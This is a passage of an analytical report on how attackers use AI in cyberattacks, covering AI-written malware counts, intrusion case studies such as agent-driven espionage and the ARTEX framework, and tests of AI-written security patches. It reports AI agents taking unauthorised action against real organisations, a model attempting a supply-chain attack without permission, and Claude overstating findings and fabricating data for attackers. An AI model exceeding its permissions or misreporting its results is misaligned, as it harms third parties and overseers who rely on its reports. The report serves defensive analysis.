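The tests also required little judgement about what mattered. AISI chose the goal and decided what counted as success, so the models did not have to work out which of a company's files were valuable, which flaw the company should fix first, or whether an action was worth the damage it might do.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents do not always leave alone what they should. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than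 earlier OpenAI models had.

A criminal might not mind if an agent exceeds its instructions, unless that draws attention. A company that runs the same agent against its own network needs someone who can set the limits, notice when the agent crosses them and stop it, even if the agent scores high on Zero Energy.

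## Counts and dissections of AI-written malware

Tests of agents show what a model can do when researchers set it up and give it a goal. Malware found in the wild gives some idea of what attackers have made with AI, though analysts usually have to infer who wrote it and how.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Only 12 of the samples turned up on customers' machines, and the company's products detected all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI makes malware easier to create, but that malware authors have not yet managed to use it to get past network defenses. These findings seem to fit the "last few percent" argument.

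The researchers took the samples from the company's malware-analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many scanners to check. They deliberately included any sample in which AI helped the malware work, helped deliver it or appeared only in its branding. For example, a cryptocurrency-mining program could qualify because its file name contained "ChatGPT".

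They then searched the company's records for the digital fingerprint of each file. Records from customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025, excluding test accounts, contained 12 of the 405 files, or 3 percent. A second set of records, covering files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis, contained about 15 to 20. The share that reached a customer is therefore closer to 4 or 5 percent, and Unit 42's estimate that about 97 percent exist only in research and test settings is slightly too high.

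Unit 42 sorts the other 97 percent into three categories but does not say how many samples each contains, except that the first is the largest:

- Proofs of concept and research code. Many of these were set to attack only the author's own machine or a private network, and kept detailed logs that no real attacker would want. Some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money.
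- Security tests. Companies, or products that simulate attacks, uploaded AI malware to check their own defences, often sending the same file several times during office hours.
- Brand abuse. This is ordinary malware disguised as an AI product. It is a real threat to anyone who downloads it, but AI contributes only the name.

The second category is based on who uploaded a file, which doesn't show who wrote it. Unit 42 says these companies test their defences with AI malware that others have publicly reported, so real attackers may have written some of the files.

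The 12 samples on customers' machines belong to five families.

| Family | Samples | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe program | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster, which gives attackers remote access | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write delivery code of this kind |
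| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier research linked its delivery to AI |
| A fake component of a security product | 1 | It arrived in campaigns that used AI brands as bait |

Unit 42 mentions seven FunkSec builds in its text but lists eight among its samples. Eight is probably right, because with seven the total would be 11. The researchers also treat seven builds in six days as a sign that a model helped to write them. This is weak evidence, because all the builds share one codebase and a programmer can produce several versions of a program in a day without AI.

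Recipe Lister was by far the most widespread of the 12. It appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but Unit 42 describes nothing in it that a model wrote or controlled. Only the FunkSec samples come with a specific claim that a model wrote part of the malware itself, so the study provides much less evidence about AI-written malware than readers might infer from the figure of 405.

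### What follows from the 3 percent

The 3 percent is the share of samples that reached a customer of one company, not the share that did what its author wanted. The other 97 percent did not necessarily fail, since some may never have been meant for use. A researcher who writes a proof of concept for a conference has finished when the demonstration works. If 345 of the 405 samples were never meant for use, the 12 that reached a customer would be 20 percent of the remaining 60, but that would still not be a success rate.

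The dates limit the conclusion further. Unit 42 published the study on August 25, 2026, but its records from customers' computers end in June 2025. They predate Heelan's exploit experiment, RAND's retest and every simulated network that an agent has completed. Unit 42 gives no cut-off date for collecting the samples. If any first appeared after June 2025, Unit 42 would have counted them as absent from customers' computers even if attackers had used them widely.

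A search of one company's records will also miss most malware that attackers use sparingly. If the company's software protected 5 percent of all possible targets (an invented figure) and an attacker used a program against ten targets chosen at random, the chance that none of them was a customer would be 60 percent. A search by fingerprint finds only files that the researchers already have. A script that a model writes for a single intrusion may never reach a public collection, in which case it would appear in neither the 405 nor the 12.

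A detection rate of 12 out of 12 also establishes little, just as 12 successful runs on Zero Energy could not establish near-perfect reliability. Eight of the samples are versions of the same ransomware, so the result is closer to five independent tests than to twelve, and products that missed one such file in five would pass five tests 33 percent of the time. Palo Alto Networks also has an obvious interest in the finding, and the study opens and closes by naming the products that made the detections.

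Unit 42's explanation for the detections is more persuasive than the count. AI changes how people write programs, but ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a product can detect that behaviour whoever wrote the code. This is good reason to expect existing defences to keep some of their value. It is less reassuring for companies that have no such product or don't monitor the one they have.

The count depends on how AI malware is defined. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* limits the term to software whose development or behaviour depends on generative AI, which would exclude the cryptocurrency miner and probably Recipe Lister. It also notes that there is no consensus on how mature AI malware is. ASIS International (2026), summarising a report by the security company CrowdStrike, says that attackers most often used AI to create resources such as malicious programs or the commands they type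 after gaining access. Any count of files leaves out some of this help, because a typed command may leave no file to collect.

### Google's five families

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a smaller, mixed collection of five malware families with what it calls novel AI capabilities.

| Family | Purpose | Role of AI | Status according to Google |
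|---|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Remote control of a machine | Contains text aimed at AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PromptFlux | Installing other software | Asks a model to rewrite the program | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Ransomware | Has a model write scripts while it runs | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Collecting documents and system information | Has a model write its commands | Observed in operations |
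| QuietVault | Stealing developers' credentials | Uses AI tools on the victim's machine to look for more | Observed in operations |

Four of the five query a model while they run, and Google does not establish that a model wrote any of them. They are therefore better evidence about malware that uses AI than about malware written by AI.

The two experimental families show how easily an unfinished program can pass for a threat. PromptFlux had incomplete features that its author had switched off, and Google saw no sign that it could compromise a network or device. Tony Gee, an outside expert interviewed by Assured Intelligence (2025), said it "doesn't work". NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that the school's own researchers built PromptLock as a proof of concept, and that the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat.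 If professional analysts can make this mistake, a novice who has just generated something similar could easily believe that it works.

APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used the PromptSteal malware against Ukraine. Google had not previously seen malware query a model in a live operation. PromptSteal ran the model's commands without checking them. Google does not report how often the commands worked, but it saw the malware's development continue, which suggests that the group found it useful. The commands performed routine tasks, such as listing information about a computer, which a model can usually get right without help.

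Assured Intelligence also reports that more than a third of leading scanners detected PromptLock and more than half detected QuietVault. Up to half of the scanners therefore missed QuietVault, which attackers were already using. The experts took these figures as reassuring, but the QuietVault result is much less reassuring than Unit 42's 12 out of 12.

### An AI feature that did nothing

In March 2026, Unit 42 published a close analysis of two kinds of malware that queried OpenAI's models. Unit 42 found three nearly identical samples of one of them, a program for stealing information. According to its own log, the program used GPT-3.5 Turbo to avoid detection, disguise its communications and adapt to each machine. The log ended with the claim that the AI integration was "100% OPERATIONAL".

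The program contacted the model and received answers, but when it requested a way to avoid detection, it only logged the name of the technique it received. It did the same with the answer to a request about disguising its communications. A third answer made it pause for a few seconds, to no useful effect, and a fourth made it add a useless message to its outgoing data. Unit 42 calls this "AI theater" and points out that the extra activity made the program easier to notice.

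This success message, like the "safe" that the invented office program printed, was unrelated to the result. Someone who read only the log would have no reason to doubt the message.

The program could still collect browser data and system information without the missing part or any help from the model, and Unit 42 considers it a functional information stealer. Its settings pointed to a local test rather than a real server, so its author may never have meant to use it in this form. Unit 42 could not tell whether a model or an inexperienced person wrote the useless features.

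In the other case, the AI feature worked. The program described the infected machine to GPT-4, asked whether it was safe to continue and acted on the answer. Malware authors have usually written fixed rules for this decision, drawing on a skilled person's judgement, so this is an early attempt to have a model supply some of the residual expertise. Unit 42 thinks a model could decide more accurately than fixed rules, but it did not measure whether this one did.

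### The Huntress script

In July 2026, the security company Huntress published *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, in which Jevon Ang and Dray Agha describe an AI-written script from a real intrusion. On June 3, an attacker entered a company's network with stolen credentials and ran the script to map the network's users and computers. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Huntress infers that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the script ran.

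The script was noisy and made no attempt to hide. It tried five methods for a single step where a human author would typically have chosen one or two, and one of the five still contained an example name that the attacker should have replaced. It also produced coloured messages and a polished web page summarising its findings. Huntress thinks the model probably added the page without being asked and the attacker accepted it.

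An expert would have noticed these faults, but they didn't stop the script from working. The example name was in the last of the five methods, so it mattered only if the other four failed. About half an hour after running the script, the attacker brought in a tool for copying data out of the network, and the theft appears to have succeeded.

The attacker could tell from error messages when the script failed to run, and the chatbot could repair it. The attacker had no comparable way to check how conspicuous the script was, and it remained crude in that respect. This may not have mattered much to a thief who planned to be gone within hours. Huntress calls the attack a "smash-and-grab" that put speed ahead of stealth.

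### The view that reliance on AI brings mistakes

Some researchers who examine malware for a living think that AI has changed less than the headlines suggest. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, reports an interview with two of them, Marcus Hutchins and Aaron Walton of the security company Expel. Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, had tried to make malware with AI, both as the expert he is and in the role of someone with no prior knowledge. His results depended on skill:

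- With low skill, he tended to get malware that did not work.
- With middling skill, he got malware that relied on very common techniques, which antivirus products were likely to catch.
- As an expert, he could do what he already did a little faster, but he found no technique that he could not have found himself.

An explanation for the middle result is that models, according to Hutchins, favour the most common answer. This often works well in ordinary programming, where common methods are usually well tested, but it works badly in malware because defenders know the common methods best. A person with middling skill can see that the program works on her own computer, but may not realise how easily a security product will recognise it.

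Hutchins's test was informal, and the account of it gives no success rates and names no models. An expert playing a novice may also behave differently from a real one. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from the security group Cisco Talos, provides better evidence of how novices perform, drawn from logs of prompts that malicious users typed into tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Unskilled users could build malicious projects that technically worked, but the projects had limited functions and the users had little ability to improve them. Advanced users built far more sophisticated tools. Talos therefore agrees with Hutchins that skill largely determines the result, but the novices in its logs did better than Hutchins did when he played one.

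Unlike malware that doesn't work, malware with limited functions can still harm a poorly defended target. Walton similarly says that AI-written malware "maybe gets the job done" where no detection is in place. Expel concludes that AI has reduced the skill attackers need without expanding what the most capable attackers can do.

Selena Larson of the email security company Proofpoint went further at a conference in Dublin on November 11, 2026, saying that AI had often made attacks less effective, according to Coker (2026) in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Proofpoint frequently finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments don't match what the code does. One group previously known for sophisticated phishing emails began sending messages that didn't match their subject lines or attachments, and some had no text. Larson also described an AI-written exploit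 for a set of browser flaws, first seen in August 2026, that often misbehaved and was noisy enough for defenders to identify easily.

The phishing example is the most informative because it compares a group with its own earlier work. Noticing that an email is blank takes no special expertise, so the group had apparently stopped checking. Coker gives no figures for the malware, and there is no comparison with human-written malware, some of which doesn't work either. If AI leads many more people to try, the number of broken programs will rise even if each person's chance of success improves.

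Attackers who rely on AI can also make mistakes unrelated to the quality of its output. Google reported in November 2025 that an Iranian state-backed group had asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script containing sensitive details of the group's own infrastructure. Google used those details to disrupt the group's campaign.

Google's researchers are less dismissive of AI than Hutchins or Larson. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports their view that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up attacks. Hutchins answers that volume was never the problem for malware authors, who were infecting millions of machines before AI. This is true of software that spreads by itself but less true of intrusions that need a person at the keyboard. Walton has himself tracked attackers who used Claude to coordinate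 work that would once have taken a larger team.

Hutchins also said in April 2026 that models could not truly reason and that a complete attack would still need human direction. Later results, such as GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy, have made much of this outdated. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one attack framework had exploited already patched flaws without human input.

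### AI-written code that nobody recognises

Nearly all of this evidence is open to a serious objection. Analysts usually identify AI-written malware by its oddities, so they will not recognise good code as AI-written if it has none. The samples they recognise will therefore look worse than AI-written malware as a whole.

Analysts can greatly overestimate the share of AI-written malware that is bad if they recognise AI's work more often in bad programs than in good ones. Suppose attackers use AI to write 1,000 programs, half of them good and half bad, and analysts recognise the AI's work in 60 percent of the bad ones but only 5 percent of the good ones. They will identify 300 bad programs and 25 good ones, and conclude that 92 percent of AI-written malware is bad.

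The usual signs of AI-written code are easy to lose. Walton looks for many emojis in the comments that explain a script, and Hutchins once used them to work out which model a state-backed group had used. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security adds tidy, uniform comments and log messages to the list. But she notes that comments disappear when a programmer compiles code into the form a computer runs. Much malware reaches analysts only in that form. In her current job, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI.

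Researchers can also wrongly attribute malware to AI. Kaye says placeholder names also appear in malware written by people who copied examples from the internet by hand, as they did before AI. The name left in the Huntress script would therefore be weak evidence by itself, though the title and the needless report make AI a much more likely explanation. According to Expel, a research paper from a prominent institution described WannaCry as AI-powered, although the attack took place in 2017. The institution later withdrew the paper.

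Analysts can misjudge how good code was produced. In January 2026, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) described an advanced set of tools for long-term access to Linux systems and credited its developers with a high level of technical expertise. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reported that AI had written almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person. The toolset had more than 88,000 lines of code about a week after work began. The researchers discovered AI's role only because the developer had accidentally exposed planning documents and source code, and they asked how many other such tools had "left no artifacts to tell".

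VoidLink shows that AI-written malware is not always crude, but it does not show that a novice can produce malware like it. Check Point believes the person directing the model was a capable developer, who gave it existing code to start from and detailed standards to follow. When the first report appeared, no one had seen VoidLink infect a real target. A count like Unit 42's would have placed it in the 97 percent that did not reach customers, even though it was better than most of the malware that did.

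The objection also weakens the claim that unskilled attackers get poor results. If a novice's agent produced malware as good as VoidLink, analysts would probably attribute it to a skilled team, as Check Point first did with VoidLink. They would continue to associate novices with bad code because they treat it as a sign that the attacker is a novice.

Records of how people used AI can avoid this difficulty because they do not depend on what the code looks like. The Talos logs are an example, and they support the link between skill and results. But they come from attackers who left their logs where researchers could find them, and more careful attackers may have been more successful. AI companies also have their own records. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about twice the number of samples in Unit 42's collection. The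 two numbers measure different things, since one account may have produced a dozen malicious programs or none. People who run freely available models on their own computers also do not appear in any company's records.

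## Reported intrusions in which attackers used AI

Reports on intrusions sometimes describe an attack from the first attempt to the theft of data, so they can show whether the attacker succeeded, which a malware sample seldom does. The details that matter for the "last few percent" argument are what the operator could have done without AI, what the AI did, where it failed or needed a person, and how well the victim was defended. Very few reports cover all four.

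### Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

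The operators were well-resourced professionals who had built their own framework for directing several copies of Claude at once. Most of the hacking tools it used were standard and free. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to the operators.

Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure is a share of effort, not a success rate. In one example, people spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude 1 to 4 hours. In another, they spent 5 to 20 minutes and Claude spent 2 to 6 hours. In these examples, people contributed about 1 to 14 percent of the total time. They decided whether to move from searching to attacking, where to use stolen credentials, and which data to take.

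The attackers also had to check the results, because Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Bad credentials are the smaller obstacle, since an agent can test a password by trying it, whereas someone has to know a little about the target to recognise that a supposed secret is already public.

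If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers breached about 15 percent of their targets. Anthropic does not describe the other targets' defences, and it was banning the group's accounts as it found them, so some attempts may have failed only because the group lost access to the model. Anthropic forecasts that less experienced groups may now be able to mount similar attacks, but this group was experienced.

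### Six hundred firewalls, January and February 2026

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a much less capable attacker. Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Their owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the firewalls' software.

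AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine work, but couldn't fix a failed exploit or find another way in when the usual approach didn't work. The attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services to write programs, draw up plans with time estimates and expected success rates, and give advice on networks the attacker had already entered. AWS says the volume and variety of the programs would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. One program had faults typical of unrefined AI code and broke on unusual input, but it worked well enough for this attacker.

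After getting past the firewalls, the attacker took over the central account directories of several organisations and copied complete databases of credentials. Most attempts at anything harder failed. The attacker's notes record patched services, closed connections and flaws that did not apply to the target system. In a final assessment of one confirmed victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected". AWS found the AI's instructions technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan, and looked for easier targets instead.

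This case fits the "last few percent" argument best. The plans looked complete, but the missing part depended on the particular network, and the user could not supply it. The attacker knew that the attempts had failed but not how to fix them. The failures mattered little, because there were hundreds of other networks to try. AWS does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate may have been tiny.

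AWS mostly describes an attacker who ran the operation and used models to plan and write programs. An AI agent that read its own error messages might have adapted where this attacker could not.

### A zero-day with an invented severity score, May 2026

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it on many targets. The exploit got past the second login step of a popular administration tool, but worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

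Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. A more careful group would have deleted these familiar signs of AI-written code.

The flaw was an error in the program's logic, and Google thinks leading models are especially good at spotting such errors. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. Google also says that its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack. Both can be true. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Google says whether the model or the criminals made the mistakes, or whether a novice would have noticed them. The case is good evidence that AI can help find a new flaw, but it doesn't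 provide any evidence that the exploit worked on a victim.

### One operator, with an agent and by hand

Unit 42 had an unusual chance to compare an AI agent with its operator, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai who claims to be a security researcher. On May 7, 2026, the operator gave a task to Hermes Agent, a program using a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the operator in that session.

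The agent looked for recent flaws with public exploits and then for machines that might have them. Its first choice failed because the machines weren't set up as the exploit required. It then surveyed ten product families and chose one with 25,209 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. The exploit failed there too because the pages it needed were behind a login. The agent had not compromised any systems when the record ended.

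In separate manual campaigns, the same operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets across both kinds of work. Confirmed successes were about 3 percent of that total, all in the manual campaigns. The true number may be higher, because the operator had deleted one list of targets.

The difference does not necessarily show the value of a human expert, because the two kinds of campaign used different flaws against different targets. The work done "by hand" may also have involved AI. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the folders where the exploits were developed, though it could not recover the conversations. The comparison may therefore be between an agent alone and a person working with one.

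Unit 42 considers the agent's failure a narrow one because it would have compromised targets with looser settings. That is somewhat generous, since the agent chose both the flaws and the targets. It found vulnerable machines before it identified that the second exploit needed a page accessible without a login. An experienced person might have checked the requirements first, but a better model, or the same model with an extra instruction, could do so too.

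The agent's worst mistake came when the operator asked for a file server. The agent started one in a folder that held the operator's keys, target lists and logs, which made them all public. The operator had been careful elsewhere, deleting files after use and turning off the storage of some conversations. But the file server worked, so the operator got no error message to warn of the problem.

### Ransomware in under ten hours

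According to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told reporters in September 2026 that an attacker had used an agentic framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one of the company's customers in less than ten hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* apparently describes the same intrusion, but it reports that the attacker used more than 50 techniques from a standard catalogue of what attackers do. This is a less startling claim, because the catalogue includes routine steps such as searching files for passwords. More than 50 is still a lot, as even the most skilled attackers in Anthropic's data averaged only about 20.

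Rubin estimated that the same work would have taken at least ten days before AI, while the written report's estimate is around two weeks. If ten days means ten eight-hour working days, the attack was about eight times faster with AI. Both time estimates are the company's own, and no human team has repeated the attack to check them.

The attacker set the objectives and made what Unit 42 calls the consequential decisions. AI agents carried out the steps, shared results and changed their plans as they went. They collected passwords and access tokens that developers had left in the company's source code and used them to get the highest level of access. The attack required no new zero-day and no exceptional skill. One control, a restriction on changing the files that configure the company's cloud systems, stopped the attacker's attempt to plant backdoors in them.

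Some of the evidence that AI was used comes from the attacker, who said so during ransom negotiations and had an incentive to seem formidable. Unit 42 also found simultaneous calls to several leading models, notes that agents had passed to each other, and scripts that looked AI-written. These findings make the use of AI credible but don't show how much of the work the person did. At the same briefing as Rubin, Unit 42's Sherrod DeGrippo said that attackers were using AI "piece by piece by piece" and were not yet running fully agentic attacks.

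Unit 42 credits the speed to someone "who understands how to deploy frontier AI agents effectively", but does not rate the attacker's hacking skill. Deploying agents effectively is also a skill, though probably quicker to learn than breaking into networks.

### ARTEX and the South Korean financial firms

Attacks on South Korean financial firms came to light on September 30, 2026. Within a week, at least seven institutions had lost personal data on at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung said people could now use AI to hack "even without specialized skills".

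CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked the campaign to ARTEX, a free program from China that runs penetration tests with little human direction. CrowdStrike had traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of AI sessions. The models used included DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The same DeepSeek model reached no internal system when researchers ran it alone in the *Beyond Automation* experiment, so a model that fails to find the way into one network can evidently be good enough for others.

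The evidence that one young man carried out the attacks on South Korean banks is weaker than headlines suggested. Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike based this attribution on personal details in the AI sessions. The company had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker, and on October 8 the police were still examining whether a group was responsible.

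The attacker's skill is uncertain as well. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers answered "All of it" when a reporter asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do. But one of the recovered sessions contained a request for a security researcher's résumé, which could mean the attacker had some training, or only that he wanted to look as if he had.

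Meyers was just as definite that the attack succeeded because the systems the attacker entered through had so little security. These were supporting systems that employees or loan brokers used, not the core banking platforms. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) lists about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. If one attacker used the same tools on all three banks, skill explains little of that difference. Two of the banks may have had better defences, or their systems may have held fewer records.

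By October 22, regulators had confirmed hacks at 16 financial companies, affecting roughly 100,000 people. Other attackers may have carried out some of these, since many people had ARTEX by then. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (November 2026) says that various attackers had used it since at least August against organisations around the world. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign, attackers went through a cloud backup service, from which they could reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

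The developer released ARTEX in July for authorised testing and withdrew it on October 8, but copies remain available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some probably belong to honest testers.

ARTEX is close to the finished tool that Schneier's script kiddies relied on. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the framework and its model carry out the remaining steps. The FBI says this lets even people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions. ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main applications, such as supplier portals and old services. It is also noisy, and in at least one intrusion, security software on the victim's machines blocked its attempts to reach the servers that control the network's accounts. The FBI warns that the noise may not help defenders much if the attack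 is over before anyone responds.

Other frameworks are less well documented. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that a suspected Chinese group had used two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google describes an automated search for weaknesses but does not report a break-in.

### What case reports leave out

Most failed attacks never become case reports. Suppose 2,000 unskilled people with AI each attack a company and 1 percent succeed, while 50 skilled people try and 40 percent succeed. Each group produces 20 victims. Someone who reads only about the victims will conclude that AI has made the unskilled as dangerous as experts, although each expert is 40 times as likely to succeed.

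The reports are also biased in the opposite direction, since the most detailed ones exist because attackers were careless. AWS found one attacker's plans and victims' data unencrypted on a public server, the Zhuhai agent published its operator's files, and the attacker in South Korea left personal details in AI sessions. As with the Talos logs, more careful attackers are probably missing from the record.

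Investigators also have to guess at an attacker's skill, and their reasoning can easily become circular. If an attacker fails often, an analyst may conclude that he is unskilled and then cite his lack of skill to explain the failures. The same can happen with defences, because almost any system looks badly protected after a breach. AWS avoids part of this problem because the attacker's notes record what blocked each attempt, which provides evidence about the defences that does not depend on the outcome.

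No case has a control group, so none measures how much AI increased what the attackers could do. Criminals were breaking into devices with weak passwords long before they had chatbots, and the attackers might have breached some of the 600 firewalls without AI. AWS's judgement that such a campaign once needed a larger and more skilled team is plausible but unproven.

Nearly everyone who publishes these cases has something to sell. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell defences, and Palo Alto Networks recommends its own services in its Unit 42 reports. Google and Amazon sell both AI and security. Anthropic's report that its model did most of a spy group's work is both embarrassing and flattering to the company. The FBI has no product, but its notice relies heavily on outside reports and so doesn't independently confirm them.

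### Operator skill and target strength

| Case | Operator's own skill | What is known of the defences | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | High | Not described | A handful of about 30 targets |
| Firewalls (AWS) | Low to medium | Weak passwords on the firewalls, patched systems behind some of them | Over 600 firewalls, repeated failures on patched systems |
| Zero-day (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Established criminals | Attacker needs a valid login first | None |
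| Zhuhai operator (Unit 42) | Self-described researcher | Logins and settings that blocked the agent | None by the agent, 3 organisations and 11 other systems by hand |
| Ransomware (Unit 42) | Not rated | Passwords in source code, restrictions on changing key files | Highest level of access, but no backdoors in the protected files |
| South Korean firms (Moon) | Relatively unskilled | Neglected supporting systems | Personal data from several firms |

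In these cases, the low-skilled attackers who succeeded with AI got in through weak passwords or neglected systems, not by breaking into well-protected ones. The framework Google reported in November fits the same pattern. It exploited flaws without human input, but those flaws had already been patched, so they remained only on systems whose owners had not installed the fix.

These cases give better evidence about the effect of target strength than about the effect of skill. In both the firewall and ransomware cases, the same operator using the same AI succeeded against weak points and failed against stronger ones, so neither skill nor the model can explain the difference. Skill can only be compared across cases, but the models, goals and targets all differ between them, and analysts have guessed at the operators' skill. The Zhuhai case comes closest to holding the other factors constant,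 but the flaws and targets still changed.

Even if the "last few percent" argument is right about AI output, attackers can still use that output to break into weak targets. An attacker who only has to guess an easy password needs little expertise beyond what the AI supplies. An opportunist can look for such targets and skip the others, as the attacker with the firewalls did. The spies, by contrast, had chosen their targets, and they had people review the AI's work at every important stage.

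The pattern may hold only for the models these attackers had. The Zhuhai agent and the attacker in South Korea used cheap models well behind the leading ones, and the firewall campaign ended months before the strongest agents of 2026 appeared. The ransomware attacker did use leading models, but against a company that kept passwords in its code, so the attack was a poor test of what those models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, a hardened network. If attackers get unrestricted access to a model that capable, patched software and strong passwords may no longer be enough to make unskilled attackers move on to other targets.

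## Tests of AI-written patches and secure code

Several attackers in the reported intrusions gave up on systems whose owners had installed the available fixes. But a faulty patch can be worse than none, because the owner assumes the flaw is fixed and stops checking it. Attackers can usually tell when a tool has failed, but a defender may not learn that a patch is faulty until someone breaks in.

### What a correct patch has to do

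A correct patch removes the cause of a flaw, not just the reported symptom. It also keeps the program working as before and adds no new flaws.

Suppose an online shop calculates a customer's bill by multiplying price by quantity, and its programmer assumed that quantities are always positive. A customer reports that an order for −1 mugs gave her a credit of $10. The programmer adds a rule that rejects the quantity −1, repeats her order, sees an error message and closes the report. But an order for −2 mugs still gives a credit of $20, because the rest of the code relies on the same faulty assumption. Rejecting every negative quantity on the order page is better, but the code for changing an existing order may rely on that assumption too. And if staff record returns as negative quantities, rejecting them everywhere will stop refunds.

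All of these patches pass a test that only repeats the customer's order. Someone choosing between them has to know the rest of the program and what the shop uses negative numbers for.

### Six difficult vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a large test of AI patches for six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws that required changes in several places to fix completely. They chose recent ones so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on the fixes. The company published the paper in August and updated it in October.

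The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, run with the settings the companies offer to approved security users. Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw, for a combined total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the published fix. The table shows the results for the other 6,080. The split between the last three rows comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

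| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

1Password had expected more than 67 percent of the patches to be clean fixes. The patches that failed usually left at least one way to exploit the original flaw, and introducing a new flaw was the least common fault.

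Some of the successes were also fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows, or over 15 percent of all patches, blocked the route to the dangerous part of the program without making that part safe. In one of the six programs, user input could reach a component that would carry out instructions hidden in the input. Both models often filtered out suspicious characters, but the correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted version. The filter stops the reported attack, but another input may get past it.

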